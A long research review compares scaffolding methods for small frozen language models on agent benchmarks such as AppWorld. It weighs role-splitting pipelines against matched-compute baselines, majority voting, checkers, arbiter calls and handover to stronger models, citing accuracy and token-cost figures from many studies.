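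In ReMe's own documentation, AgentScope's *Experiement Overview* gives the plain Qwen3-8B agent a success rate of only 8.3% for a single run, which lies within McClendon and colleagues' confidence interval. It mentions an internal version of AppWorld that may differ slightly. AgentScope's *Experiment Quick Start Guide*, which explains how to reproduce these results, uses the development tasks instead of test-normal, so the tasks may explain part of the difference from 14.97%. Still, the project's two published baselines for the same model are almost seven points apart, about twice the gain from the three-role pipeline at full precision.

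That gain may come mainly from repairing damage done by greedy decoding and a short window, in which case better settings would achieve as much without any extra roles. The pipeline might equally add six or more tasks to a baseline of 25. Running it with Cao and colleagues' settings would test this.

Cao and colleagues' experiment supports the broader idea that a scaffold can improve a frozen Qwen3-8B. ReMe, a memory system, has the model extract lessons from its runs on 90 training tasks, for example that logging in to the phone app requires a phone number as the username. It then adds the most relevant lessons to the prompt for each new task. With a fixed set of lessons, the average success rate rose from 14.97% to 17.06%. It reached 24.70% when the system also learned from the test tasks as it worked through them, but this version requires information about which runs succeeded, which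 is often unavailable in real use. Adding structure does not always help, since two other memory systems lowered the success rate to 12.95% and 11.46%.

### Scaffolds that rely on ordinary code

The gains are much larger when the scaffold takes work away from the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), various models, most of them stronger than GPT-5.4-mini, wrote scaffolds for it. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what the people in a story believe or want, and each model could test its scaffold on 195 of them. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds improved on that, with an average of 76% and a best score of 91%.

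In many of these scaffolds, the small model had little to do. On the benchmark with the most regular questions, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of them without calling the model. One scaffold, written by Claude Opus 4.7, answered every question on all four benchmarks this way and still scored 88%. Across the runs for which Qian and colleagues had data, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code answered (correlation 0.72). This is an effective way to get right answers, but a scaffold that never calls the small model has replaced it rather than repaired its failures.

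Qian and colleagues also credit strict checks on answer format. All 57 scaffolds had these checks, so there is no comparison group for measuring their effect. Seven scaffolds included a verification pass, the technique closest to the corrector, and averaged 68%, compared with 78% for the rest. The builders chose their own techniques, so the gap may only reflect weaker builders choosing verification more often.

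Ordinary code also helps with agent tasks, though they offer fewer shortcuts than questions about a story. Yang and colleagues tested three small models on seven business tasks, and used an automated system to read the failed runs and rewrite the scaffold. Performance improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations of task and model. In reviewing budget requests, a small Gemma model went from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above the 97.3% of the much more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro.

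The new scaffold for that task gave the model a fixed plan and a shorter list of tools. It also included a few lines of code that block the same message from being sent to the same person twice and prompt the model to move on. This stops that loop without a second call to the model, and code of this kind cannot generate a made-up placeholder.

Even strong models benefit from such checks. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) describes an industrial system in which a strong model drafts software that connects business applications. About twenty fixed routines then repair the identifiers and references that the model consistently gets wrong. A critic may suggest further changes, but the system keeps a change only if it creates no new structural defect.

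The three-role pipeline could do the same with little extra work. A short program can compare argument names with AppWorld's documentation and reject a patch that contains `your_access_token`. If a failure is mechanical, a mechanical check usually takes less compute and is more dependable than asking the model that made the mistake to review it.

Two studies disagree on whether weaker or stronger models gain more. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini improved by 26 points and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash by 11, with scaffolds from the same five builders. The scaffolds made Gemini worse in nine of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where it had already done well. But among the small models that Yang and colleagues tested, the more capable ones gained 48.8% and the less capable ones 15.5%.

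Both can be true, because structure has few mistakes to repair in a model that is nearly always right and cannot help one that can barely do the task. Qwen3-8B seems to be too weak to benefit on AppWorld's medium and hard tasks, where the pipeline brought no gain at full precision.

### Small models that revise their own scaffold

Most of Qian and colleagues' builders were stronger than the model they were helping, but someone with only one small model has no stronger builder to use. GPT-5.4-mini, however, gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it wrote for itself. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with even smaller frozen models, of 4 to 14 billion weights, in *PACE* (Prompt And Control Logic Evolution).

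The model first rewrites its own prompts. Once a round of rewriting improves accuracy by one percentage point or less, the model may also propose changes to the surrounding code, such as a better parser, a retry after an invalid answer or a vote among several samples. PACE then compares the old and new versions on questions reserved for this comparison, and keeps the new one only if it is more than two points better.

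Qwen3.5-9B improved from 81.8% to 88.9% on a general knowledge test and from 69.7% to 76.1% on an instruction-following test. The largest gain was on questions that require several facts, where Ministral-3-14B rose from 59.6% to 77.4%, though Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77.5%. These scores are averages over ten runs, so they are much more reliable than the AppWorld result.

PACE needed the comparison on held-back questions to screen out unhelpful changes. Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B proposed 140 changes to the code, of which 118 ran without crashing, and PACE rejected 38 of those because they did not help enough. When Ling and colleagues let Qwen3.5-9B adopt its changes without the comparison, its score for following instructions dropped from 76.1% to 72.3%. A frozen small model can evidently suggest useful repairs but is bad at selecting them. On AppWorld, the corrector's patches go straight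 to the environment without such a test.

Ling and colleagues also found that better prompts removed most of the formatting and parsing errors, and the remaining failures were increasingly errors of reasoning. This resembles the unmasking that McClendon and colleagues describe, though each count comes from only 20 questions.

On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, the results are mixed. On retail tasks, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 79.1% to 81.7% in single runs, and from 62.6% to 66.1% when all four runs had to succeed. On airline tasks, Qwen3-4B improved from 26.5% to 27.5% in single runs, but the share it solved in all four runs fell from 12% to 6%, or from six tasks to three. Ling and colleagues nevertheless write that PACE achieved the best results in every configuration.

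Many of the code changes use more tokens because they draw extra samples or add a checking step. The final version for the general-knowledge test used about 3.6 times as many tokens per question as the original, and the final version for the instruction-following test used about 5.1 times as many. The plain models in the main comparison were not given a similar increase.

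## The case that role-splitting is only extra computation

McClendon and colleagues did not test a plain agent with equal computation, so their gain could come from the extra calls alone. Sceptics expect most such gains to disappear under a matched budget, where both systems may use the same amount of a resource such as tokens or calls. Some also argue that roles sharing one model cannot add anything in principle, because a single call given all the text could do the same work.

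### One conversation in place of several roles

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, point out that most multi-agent systems use the same model for every agent. The agents differ only in their instructions, their tools and their place in the sequence, so the model should be able to play each role in turn within a single conversation.

Their proposition makes this precise. Let h be the visible history before a step, p the instructions for the role that acts next, and b the shared model. The workflow draws its next message from b(· | p, h). A single conversation with the same history and the same instructions draws from exactly the same distribution. If the two have matched at every step so far, they also match at the next one, so by induction their complete transcripts have the same distribution. The proposition needs three conditions:

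- The tools have the same effects whenever they receive the same inputs.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs.
- Decoding is deterministic, or both systems use the same random draws.

The three-role pipeline more or less meets all of these conditions, except that the proposition assumes every role has the same history, h. The corrector does not receive the history, so the proposition does not cover it. A single conversation could imitate the corrector only by hiding everything except the draft, the documentation and the last error during one call and then restoring the history, which would make it equivalent to the three-role pipeline. Xu and colleagues' own program adds each role's instructions to the end of the conversation and keeps all the earlier text. The summariser is easier to cover, because Xu and colleagues allow the program to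 replace a stretch of conversation with a summary if this does not change which role comes next.

The practical advantage of one conversation is its cost. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values for every token, and a server can store these in what engineers call a KV cache. If the next prompt begins with the same text, only the new tokens need processing. With L tokens in the prompt at a step, ΔL of them new, and g tokens of output, the costs are roughly

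separate agents: Σ (L + g)

one conversation: Σ (ΔL + g)

If a conversation grows by 500 tokens at each of ten steps, separate agents process 27,500 prompt tokens, while a single conversation that reuses earlier computation processes 5,000. The three-role pipeline could not save nearly as much. The corrector's input hardly overlaps with the agent's, and each new summary changes text in the middle of the history, so the server must recompute everything after that point.

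Xu and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-4o mini. They had a stronger model search for good workflows using two methods, AFlow and their own OneFlow, then ran each workflow both ways.

| Benchmark | Plain model | AFlow, separate | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
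| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

One conversation did about as well as separate agents and usually cost less. On HotpotQA, running AFlow's workflow as one conversation lowered the cost from $1.44 to $0.53, an estimate that assumes ideal caching.

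The table counts against the view that roles are only computation, because the workflows nearly always beat the plain model. OneFlow with separate agents also beat a vote among five sampled answers on all six benchmarks, and cost less to run on each. The vote may have been a weak baseline, however. Xu and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for all methods, which would leave the samples with little variety, and on MATH the vote scored 37.7 where a single chain of reasoning scored 50.9. The costs also exclude the search that found the workflows. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the need for separate contexts, not on the value of a well-chosen sequence of instructions.

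They repeated the HumanEval test with Qwen3-8B, the model in the AppWorld experiment. AFlow's workflow scored 86.8% with separate calls and 90.5% in one conversation, a difference of about six problems out of 164. OneFlow's went from 87.0% to 87.4%. If one conversation simulated the separate roles, these scores should have been equal. They differ because the roles received more text in one conversation, where AFlow's input grew from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens per problem. More text helped here, but it seems to have hurt AFlow on HotpotQA, where the score fell by almost four points. So it matters what each role reads, which is what McClendon and colleagues changed. A HumanEval history contains a few attempts at one function, so it is a poor guide to a history full of failed API calls.

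### A message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message that one agent computes from C and passes to another. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality states that

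I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

The lowest possible error when guessing Y from C is no higher than when guessing Y from M. Someone who has C can compute M the same way the first agent did, apply any rule for guessing Y from M, and be right just as often. They may also have a better rule that uses something M leaves out.

This applies to every summary, but it describes the best possible use of the context, and an eight-billion-weight model falls far short of that. Tran and Kiela account for this with C̃, the degraded context that the model effectively uses. The inequality guarantees that C̃ is no more informative than C. It does not determine whether C̃ or M is more informative, so a short message can work better than a long context that the model uses poorly.

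The plain AppWorld agent loses more than this, because its scaffold cuts the history to fit the context window. The summariser runs before the window is full, so it can keep an access token that cutting the history would remove. The inequality does not rule out a gain from keeping it.

Tran and Kiela compared a single call with several multi-agent designs on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that each require several facts. They tested four models and limited the total number of thinking tokens, meaning tokens of intermediate reasoning. In the sequential design, which is the closest to the three-role pipeline, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order and pass messages forward, and another call combines the results. In the parallel design, workers with different roles receive the whole question. The averages over all models and both question sets follow.

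| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

On average, the multi-agent designs led only at the 100-token limit, where Tran and Kiela say no system produced useful reasoning. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the standard single agent on MuSiQue at every limit.

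The sequential design's lower accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Qwen3-30B with a 1,000-token limit, only the single agent was right on 96 and only the sequential design was right on 60. If the two designs were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Tran and Kiela found that the sequential design tended to consider more candidates and drift away from the question. When only the sequential design was right, they found that the single agent had often not explored enough.

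They also damaged the input to see when the ranking would change. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the sequential design outperformed the single agent. When they deleted tokens, the sequential design at best matched the single agent, at a moderate deletion rate, and was slightly worse again at the highest rate. When they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent performed better throughout.

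This result does not apply directly to the summariser, even though truncation is a form of deletion. Tran and Kiela damaged the text before either system read it, and no pipeline can recover a word it never received. The summariser reads the history before truncation removes anything. Their experiments also involved no tools, and hence no error messages or documentation.

### When a handoff is worth its cost

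Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to calculate when the exception applies. In their model, a single agent becomes more likely to fail at each step as its context grows. A fresh agent starts with a short context but depends on a summary that may have lost information. Splitting the work helps once the failures it avoids outweigh the losses from the summaries.

They illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400 and each summary takes 300. With c tokens in the context, a step succeeds with probability e^(−g), where

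g = 0.002 + 0.000005c.

A handoff ruins the task about 2% of the time. If the split system hands over to a new agent after every step, these numbers imply that it has a 75% chance of finishing ten steps, compared with 84% for the single agent. At about 22 steps, both have a 52% chance. At 50 steps, the split system has a 22% chance and the single agent 6%.

Anchan and Sen chose these values only for illustration, but they also actually ran the task with one model. They measured how its accuracy fell with context length and how much it lost in a handoff, then predicted that five-step agents would start to do better at a depth of ten steps. The split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test ten steps or fewer, so nobody has checked whether the advantage begins at ten.

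By this reasoning, summarising is also a handoff, from the agent to a later call of the same agent. It helps less than a fresh start would, because the scaffold keeps part of the history in full. How much information the handoff loses depends on the quality of Qwen3-8B's summaries.

### Dividing a gain into computation and coordination

Even if roles can help in principle, the reported gains may come from somewhere else. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *More Agents, More Samples, or More Thinking?*, splits the advantage of a multi-agent system over one greedy run into two parts:

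p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_G].

Here p_A is the accuracy of the multi-agent system, p_G is that of the greedy run, and f(B) is the best accuracy achievable with the same budget B without communication between agents. The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of computation. The equation holds for any value of f(B), because f(B) cancels, but it is useful only with a good estimate of f(B). Nobody knows the best possible system, so researchers use a baseline such as self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. Since f(B) is at least as high as the accuracy of any baseline within the budget, subtracting the baseline's accuracy from p_A gives an upper limit on the coordination effect.

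In Choi and colleagues' experiment with debating agents, which is included in the audit below, the extra samples raised the average score and the debate then lowered it. Over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run averaged 67.0%. A vote on the answers that the five agents gave before debating averaged 74.7%, nearly eight points higher. After the debate, the average was 71.5%, about three points below the vote.

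Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. In 123 comparisons that had both a greedy and a sampled baseline, the multi-agent system beat the single greedy run, but in 53 of these it did not beat the sampled baseline. Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points worse on average and did no better than the baseline in 74% of cases.

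Only 15 of the 53 vanished gains were clearly larger than chance to begin with. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines but only 1.2 against baselines with a matched resource, and the second figure comes from two studies. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, and much of the material concerns debate, which is quite unlike summarising or correcting code. Agent tasks are rare, though one study contributes 18 configurations on software and terminal tasks, five of which beat the single agent. The audit is weak evidence of how often roles help in general, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not present it as a measure of that.

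The definitions also create a difficulty for the three-role pipeline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a series of calls as one thread if each call reads only the task and the earlier outputs of that series, and treats anything within one thread as computation. The audit therefore classifies Tran and Kiela's sequential design as a single agent that thinks for longer. The summariser, agent and corrector form a similar chain, so their entire gain would count as computation, however well McClendon and colleagues had arranged the calls. But this classification doesn't show whether their arrangement uses the calls better than a plain agent would, which is the point in dispute.

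Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled test with Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 questions from a general knowledge and reasoning test, five copies of the model debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but all five debating copies ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

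A second test gave each agent only part of the evidence, so they would need to communicate. The evidence that all of them received favoured a wrong answer, and the evidence divided among them favoured the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, better than a vote among the same agents but below the 25% expected from random guessing. When the agents instead received messages about unrelated questions, debate scored 24.8%. A single call with all the evidence scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens. If all the information fits in one prompt, dividing it among copies of a small model looks much worse than giving it all to one copy.

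### Small models with more calls

Extra computation doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B five roles, with separate calls to restate the task, plan, solve, check and give the final answer. They compared this with a single call and with two calls, the second reviewing the first.

| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | HumanEval | Tokens |
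|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 75.0% | 295 | 96.3% | 466 |
| Five roles, JSON | 45.0% | 8,688 | 56.0% | 9,726 |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% | 3,098 | 81.7% | 3,881 |
| Two calls | 86.2% | 416 | 66.5% | 1,260 |

JSON is a strict format for structured data, and the model often made errors in it. The program then passed the broken text to the next role, and errors accumulated. Switching to plain text recovered 37 points on GSM8K without any change to the roles. The JSON figures come from smaller samples (200 and 50 problems), but the differences are too large for this to matter much.

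The title overstates the second call's contribution. In the two-call method, the first call alone scored 85.4% on GSM8K, and the second corrected five answers and made one correct answer wrong. Most of the advantage over the 75.0% baseline must therefore come from the first call, presumably from its prompt. A single well-prompted call also beat five roles that used eight times as many tokens.

On HumanEval, the second call fixed four programs and broke 51. Its instructions required it always to present a final function, and the model rewrote code that was already correct. When Prajapati and Mohite removed this requirement, the second call fixed two programs and broke none. The corrector in the three-role pipeline has a similar requirement, since it must return exactly one code block whether or not the draft needs a change. McClendon and colleagues do not report how many correct drafts the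 corrector broke.

These tasks are still single questions with short answers. The closest test on agent tasks is *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026), which used one frozen model with seven billion weights as planner, executor and critic. A program improved the prompts by trial and error and was allowed the same total number of model calls for a team as for a single agent.

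On 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household game also used in the ReAct experiments, better prompts raised the single agent's success rate by almost ten percentage points, to 75.4%. The three-role team reached 76.9% but made 32 model calls per task, compared with the single agent's 18. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed and failed seven that it solved, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). On a simulated shopping site, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this gap could also be chance.

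The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and when the default versions of these roles ran, the critic never changed the executor's decision. Dylan and colleagues conclude that structure adds computation without a benefit. That may well be the usual outcome for a frozen model of this size, but their result doesn't rule out a gain like the one on AppWorld. Based on nine gains and seven losses, the 95% interval for the team's advantage runs from about −4 to +7 points, which includes the three-role pipeline's gain of less than four points at full precision. Their critic was also much weaker than McClendon and colleagues' corrector, since it added a one-line comment when the agent stalled, whereas the corrector receives documentation and replaces the code.

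A matched-token study of tax decisions, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026), gives weak evidence that role-splitting is more than extra computation. It tested a model on 40 invented cross-border sales, five times each. The model had to classify the goods, determine the country and tax rate, check for exemptions and decide who pays. Two workers, each responsible for part of this, got 83.0% right. A single agent got 75.5%, and 76.5% when Santos tuned its prompt to use a similar number of tokens. The 6.5-point gap between the two workers and the tuned agent has a 95% interval from −2.5 to +16.5, so it is inconclusive. But the extra tokens raised the single agent's score by only one point, less than one would expect if tokens were all that mattered.

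One of Santos's stress tests suggests that extra computation can explain the gains. When a forced timeout made a single worker start again, its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 88.0%, higher than that of any split design, but it used almost three times as many tokens. Santos thinks that the repeated attempts, filtered by automatic checks, worked like extra samples. The finding was unplanned and came from a small set of cases.

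Another stress test inserted one false but correctly formatted record. Accuracy fell to 34.5% with two workers and to 56.0% with the single agent. Part of this difference comes from timing, since the single agent had already produced the rest of its answer when the false record went in. But a false record can cause errors in any pipeline where later calls treat earlier outputs as fact. A wrong user ID in a summary would pass through the three-role pipeline in much the same way.

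The kind of task probably explains some of the disagreement. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that standard multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on terminal work and on writing whole code repositories, where each step depends on the one before. Its best multi-agent results came on research tasks and everyday assignments, with a method that adapts to the task's structure. AppWorld tasks are mostly chains of dependent steps, the kind that looks less promising for multi-agent methods.

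### What the three-role pipeline can say in reply

Defenders of the pipeline can point out that AppWorld does not meet the conditions these arguments assume. The data processing inequality requires a message that depends only on the agent's context, but the corrector's patch also depends on documentation that the scaffold fetched from outside, so it can contain information the agent lacked. The agent and the corrector also hold different information, and truncation degrades the plain agent's context. Each of these differences could allow the pipeline to outperform the plain agent.

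New information is a weaker defence of role-splitting than it looks. Anchan and Sen describe a theorem by Ao and colleagues that a network of agents without new signals from outside can never beat an ideal central decision-maker with the same information. New documentation breaks that condition, but only until the plain agent receives it too, and the AppWorld experiment lacks that control. Error messages don't give the corrector an information advantage, because the plain agent already receives them.

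There is a similar disagreement about a result with a much stronger model, GPT-5. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that a workflow designed by experts raised its score from 57.0% to 96.5% on a task with a lot of context. Anchan and Sen count this as a success for decomposition, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the gain to tools the single agent didn't have.

The designers also chose to give the agent and the corrector different information. The hidden-evidence test suggests that a model does much better with everything in one prompt, provided that it fits. A 12,000-token window may be too small, and the pipeline then has an advantage because the corrector's documentation is gone after one call. In the agent's history, it would take up space at every later step until the summariser removed it. A plain scaffold could also do this by showing the documentation once and then deleting it.

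The effect of history isolation is harder to attribute to extra computation. A plain agent with more steps, more tokens and the right documentation still reads its own failed attempts before it writes the next one. If reading those attempts makes the same mistake more likely, as it did in Gumaan's experiments with smaller models, a call that cannot read them may reduce repeated mistakes in a way that extra computation in the same conversation would not.

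## The case for sampling or searching over alternatives

The three-role pipeline uses three model calls per step on a single attempt, with each call building on the one before. The alternative is to have the model generate several answers, actions or whole runs and keep the best. Each answer is a random sample, and the model's other samples often include a better one, though identifying it is the hard part.

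### Voting among samples

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 for questions where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A program samples several chains of reasoning at a temperature above 0 and returns the most common final answer.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. A vote among five attempts is right if at least three of them are right, which has probability

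C(5,3) · 0.6³ · 0.4² + C(5,4) · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Five times the computation therefore raises accuracy by eight percentage points, and 25 votes would raise it to about 85%. If a question has many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, for example with 30% of the votes when the wrong votes are spread over many answers.

Voting makes things worse when the most common answer is wrong. A model that is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question drops to 32% with five votes, and further with more. Voting can lower accuracy even when the model's average is above 50%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which averages 60%. Five votes raise the first half to 99% and lower the second to 16%, so the average falls to 58%. Voting can only cancel out mistakes that vary between samples, and samples from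 one model often share mistakes because they share its weights and prompt.

In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) report that voting improved results particularly little for the extra tokens it used. Their models read hospital notes and chose the patient's diagnoses from a list. With Llama-3.1-70B, self-consistency used about 19,000 tokens per note, compared with about 1,900 for a single call. It raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly accepted diagnoses, only from 78.68 to 78.91.

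However, the study is weak evidence against voting. Lu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every call, so the ten samples could hardly differ. Another of their baselines, a vote among several agents with identical prompts, scored 85.84 with only 6,300 tokens. It should have had the same problem at temperature 0, so its advantage probably comes from a difference in the prompts. With GPT-OSS-20B, that baseline scored below a single call.

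### Picking the best run with a checker

A vote is unnecessary if someone can recognise a correct run. What matters then is pass@k, which for k independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.6 and k = 5, the chance that at least one independent sample is correct is 99%, compared with 68% for a majority vote. Even a model that is right only 10% of the time would have a 41% chance of producing at least one correct sample.

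These figures are upper limits because they assume a perfect checker and the same chance of success on every task. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the plain Qwen3-8B agent in ReMe's tests succeeded at least once in four runs on only 32.85% of tasks, compared with the 48% its average success rate would imply.

An imperfect checker lowers the ceiling further. Suppose it accepts every correct run but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user keeps the first run it accepts. That run is correct with probability

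p / (p + f(1 − p)),

however many runs the user is willing to pay for. With f = 0.1, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches 94%. The plain agent of McClendon and colleagues, at 5.4%, would reach 36%. That would be a huge improvement, but almost two thirds of the accepted runs would still be wrong. The weaker the model, the better its checker has to be.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that researchers should compare elaborate agents with simple baselines, such as trying again when a program fails its example tests. On short programming problems, simple baselines did about as well as far more complicated agents and cost less. An AppWorld agent has no example tests to show it when to try again.

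### Voting on actions

A model can produce ten answers to a question and discard nine without consequence, but an agent's actions change its environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of several runs that share one live workspace. If one run deletes a file, the file is missing for the others too. Comparing whole runs safely requires a separate copy of the environment for each run or a way to reset it, which AppWorld provides but a real bank does not.

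Votes on actions are also hard to count. Two correct programs may use different variable names or request the same data in a different order, and a simple vote would count them as different answers. One can ask a model which programs are equivalent, but this requires more calls and produces some wrong judgements. In a simulator, it would be cleaner to let each run finish in its own copy and vote on the final state of the databases.

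Voting on each action needs no copies, because only the winning action runs. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120b on two sets of web-browsing tasks. At each step the model proposed several actions, another call grouped the equivalent ones, and the agent carried out the one proposed most often.

| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
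|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, using 19 times as many tokens raised the score by about four points, which could be chance even though the scores are averages over three runs. On Online-Mind2Web, where tasks take more steps, voting lowered the score from 22.6% to 15.1%. Those figures come from single runs on 300 tasks, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

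Lee and colleagues suspect that the votes were split among actions that meant the same thing but were worded differently. Another possible reason is that voting reinforces the model's habits. Qwen3-8B tends to call an endpoint without reading its documentation. If eight out of ten candidates do this, a single sample gives the agent a 20% chance of reading the documentation, while a vote gives it almost none.

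They then replaced the vote with an arbiter, another call to the same model, which receives the candidates and chooses one. With five candidates, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% but made almost no difference on WebArena-Lite. The arbiter did well when the candidates disagreed and badly when it overruled a clear majority. Runs in which it never overruled a clear majority succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the other runs. This does not prove that overruling caused the failures, since the arbiter may have done it more often on hard tasks.

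The best method called the arbiter only when the vote was close. It reached 47.9% on WebArena-Lite with 405,000 tokens per task, while the five-candidate vote used more tokens and reached 42.4%. On Online-Mind2Web it reached 32.0% with 922,000 tokens. These results use the best-performing threshold for deciding when a vote is close, which a user would not know in advance. Averaged over all the thresholds tested, the WebArena-Lite figure was 45.6%.

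### Disagreement as a reason to ask for help

If samples can agree for the wrong reasons, their disagreement may be a more useful signal than their agreement. *Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025; on the ICLR 2026 programme) uses disagreement to decide when a cheap model should hand over to an expensive one. GPT-4.1-mini proposes three actions at each step. If all three agree, the agent carries out the first. Otherwise Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses the action. On AppWorld, where the actions are blocks of code, GPT-4.1-mini also judges whether they are equivalent.

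The cheap model also gets examples from the expensive model, which first completes a few hundred practice tasks. At every step, the scaffold retrieves the most similar moments from those runs and adds them to the cheap model's prompt, without changing either model's weights.

| | ALFWorld success | Relative cost | AppWorld success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18% | 0.31 | 28% | 0.09 |
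| With examples | 87% | 0.43 | 55% | 0.15 |
| With examples and handover | 96% | 0.41 | 66% | 0.29 |
| Expensive model alone | 89% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from the examples. The handover added another 11 points on AppWorld and nearly doubled the cost. These figures exclude the cost of the practice runs, which matters less as the number of tasks grows. On AppWorld's hard tasks, the examples and handover together reached only 43%, compared with 71% for the expensive model.

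Someone with one small frozen model has no other model to pass the task to, but the signal could trigger something else. When three drafts disagree about a parameter's name, the scaffold could fetch the documentation. It could also skip the corrector when the drafts agree, which would give the corrector fewer chances to introduce errors into correct drafts.

### Choosing among whole runs

A whole run can recover from a strange first step. Two runs with different first steps may also uncover different information, so it means more when they reach the same result. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with hidden tests for the fixes. Their models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network, so the researchers could compare which parts each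 candidate fix had used.

When only one of two complete attempts was correct, it agreed more with the remaining attempts than the incorrect one did about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For alternatives drawn at the same step, the figure was 69% for short pieces of code but only 52% for long ones.

Picking the most typical of four attempts, as judged from the network's internals, raised the average success rate of the gpt-oss models from 44.9% to 48.2%. Comparing only the text of the fixes gave 48.0%, so a developer without access to those internals would lose little.

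*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of these methods on one agent. The team ran GPT-4.1 on 165 questions from GAIA, which mostly require searching the web and reading files. These runs change little in their environment, so several can proceed in parallel. Every method considered four candidates at a time. Beam search kept the two most promising partial runs at each step, and tree search ran several beam searches in separate branches. A model then chose among the candidates, either by comparing them directly or by scoring each one.

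| Method | Direct comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four whole runs | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Best of four at each step | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Beam search | 57.0% | 53.9% |
| Tree search | 55.8% | 50.9% |

A single run scored 55.8%, the same as the best version of tree search. The simplest method did best, and methods gained less the more often they relied on the model's judgement along the way. The best method answered 12 more questions correctly than a single run, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.18 on the simple test). The team matched the number of candidates rather than the number of tokens, so the table doesn't show which method does best with a fixed number of tokens.

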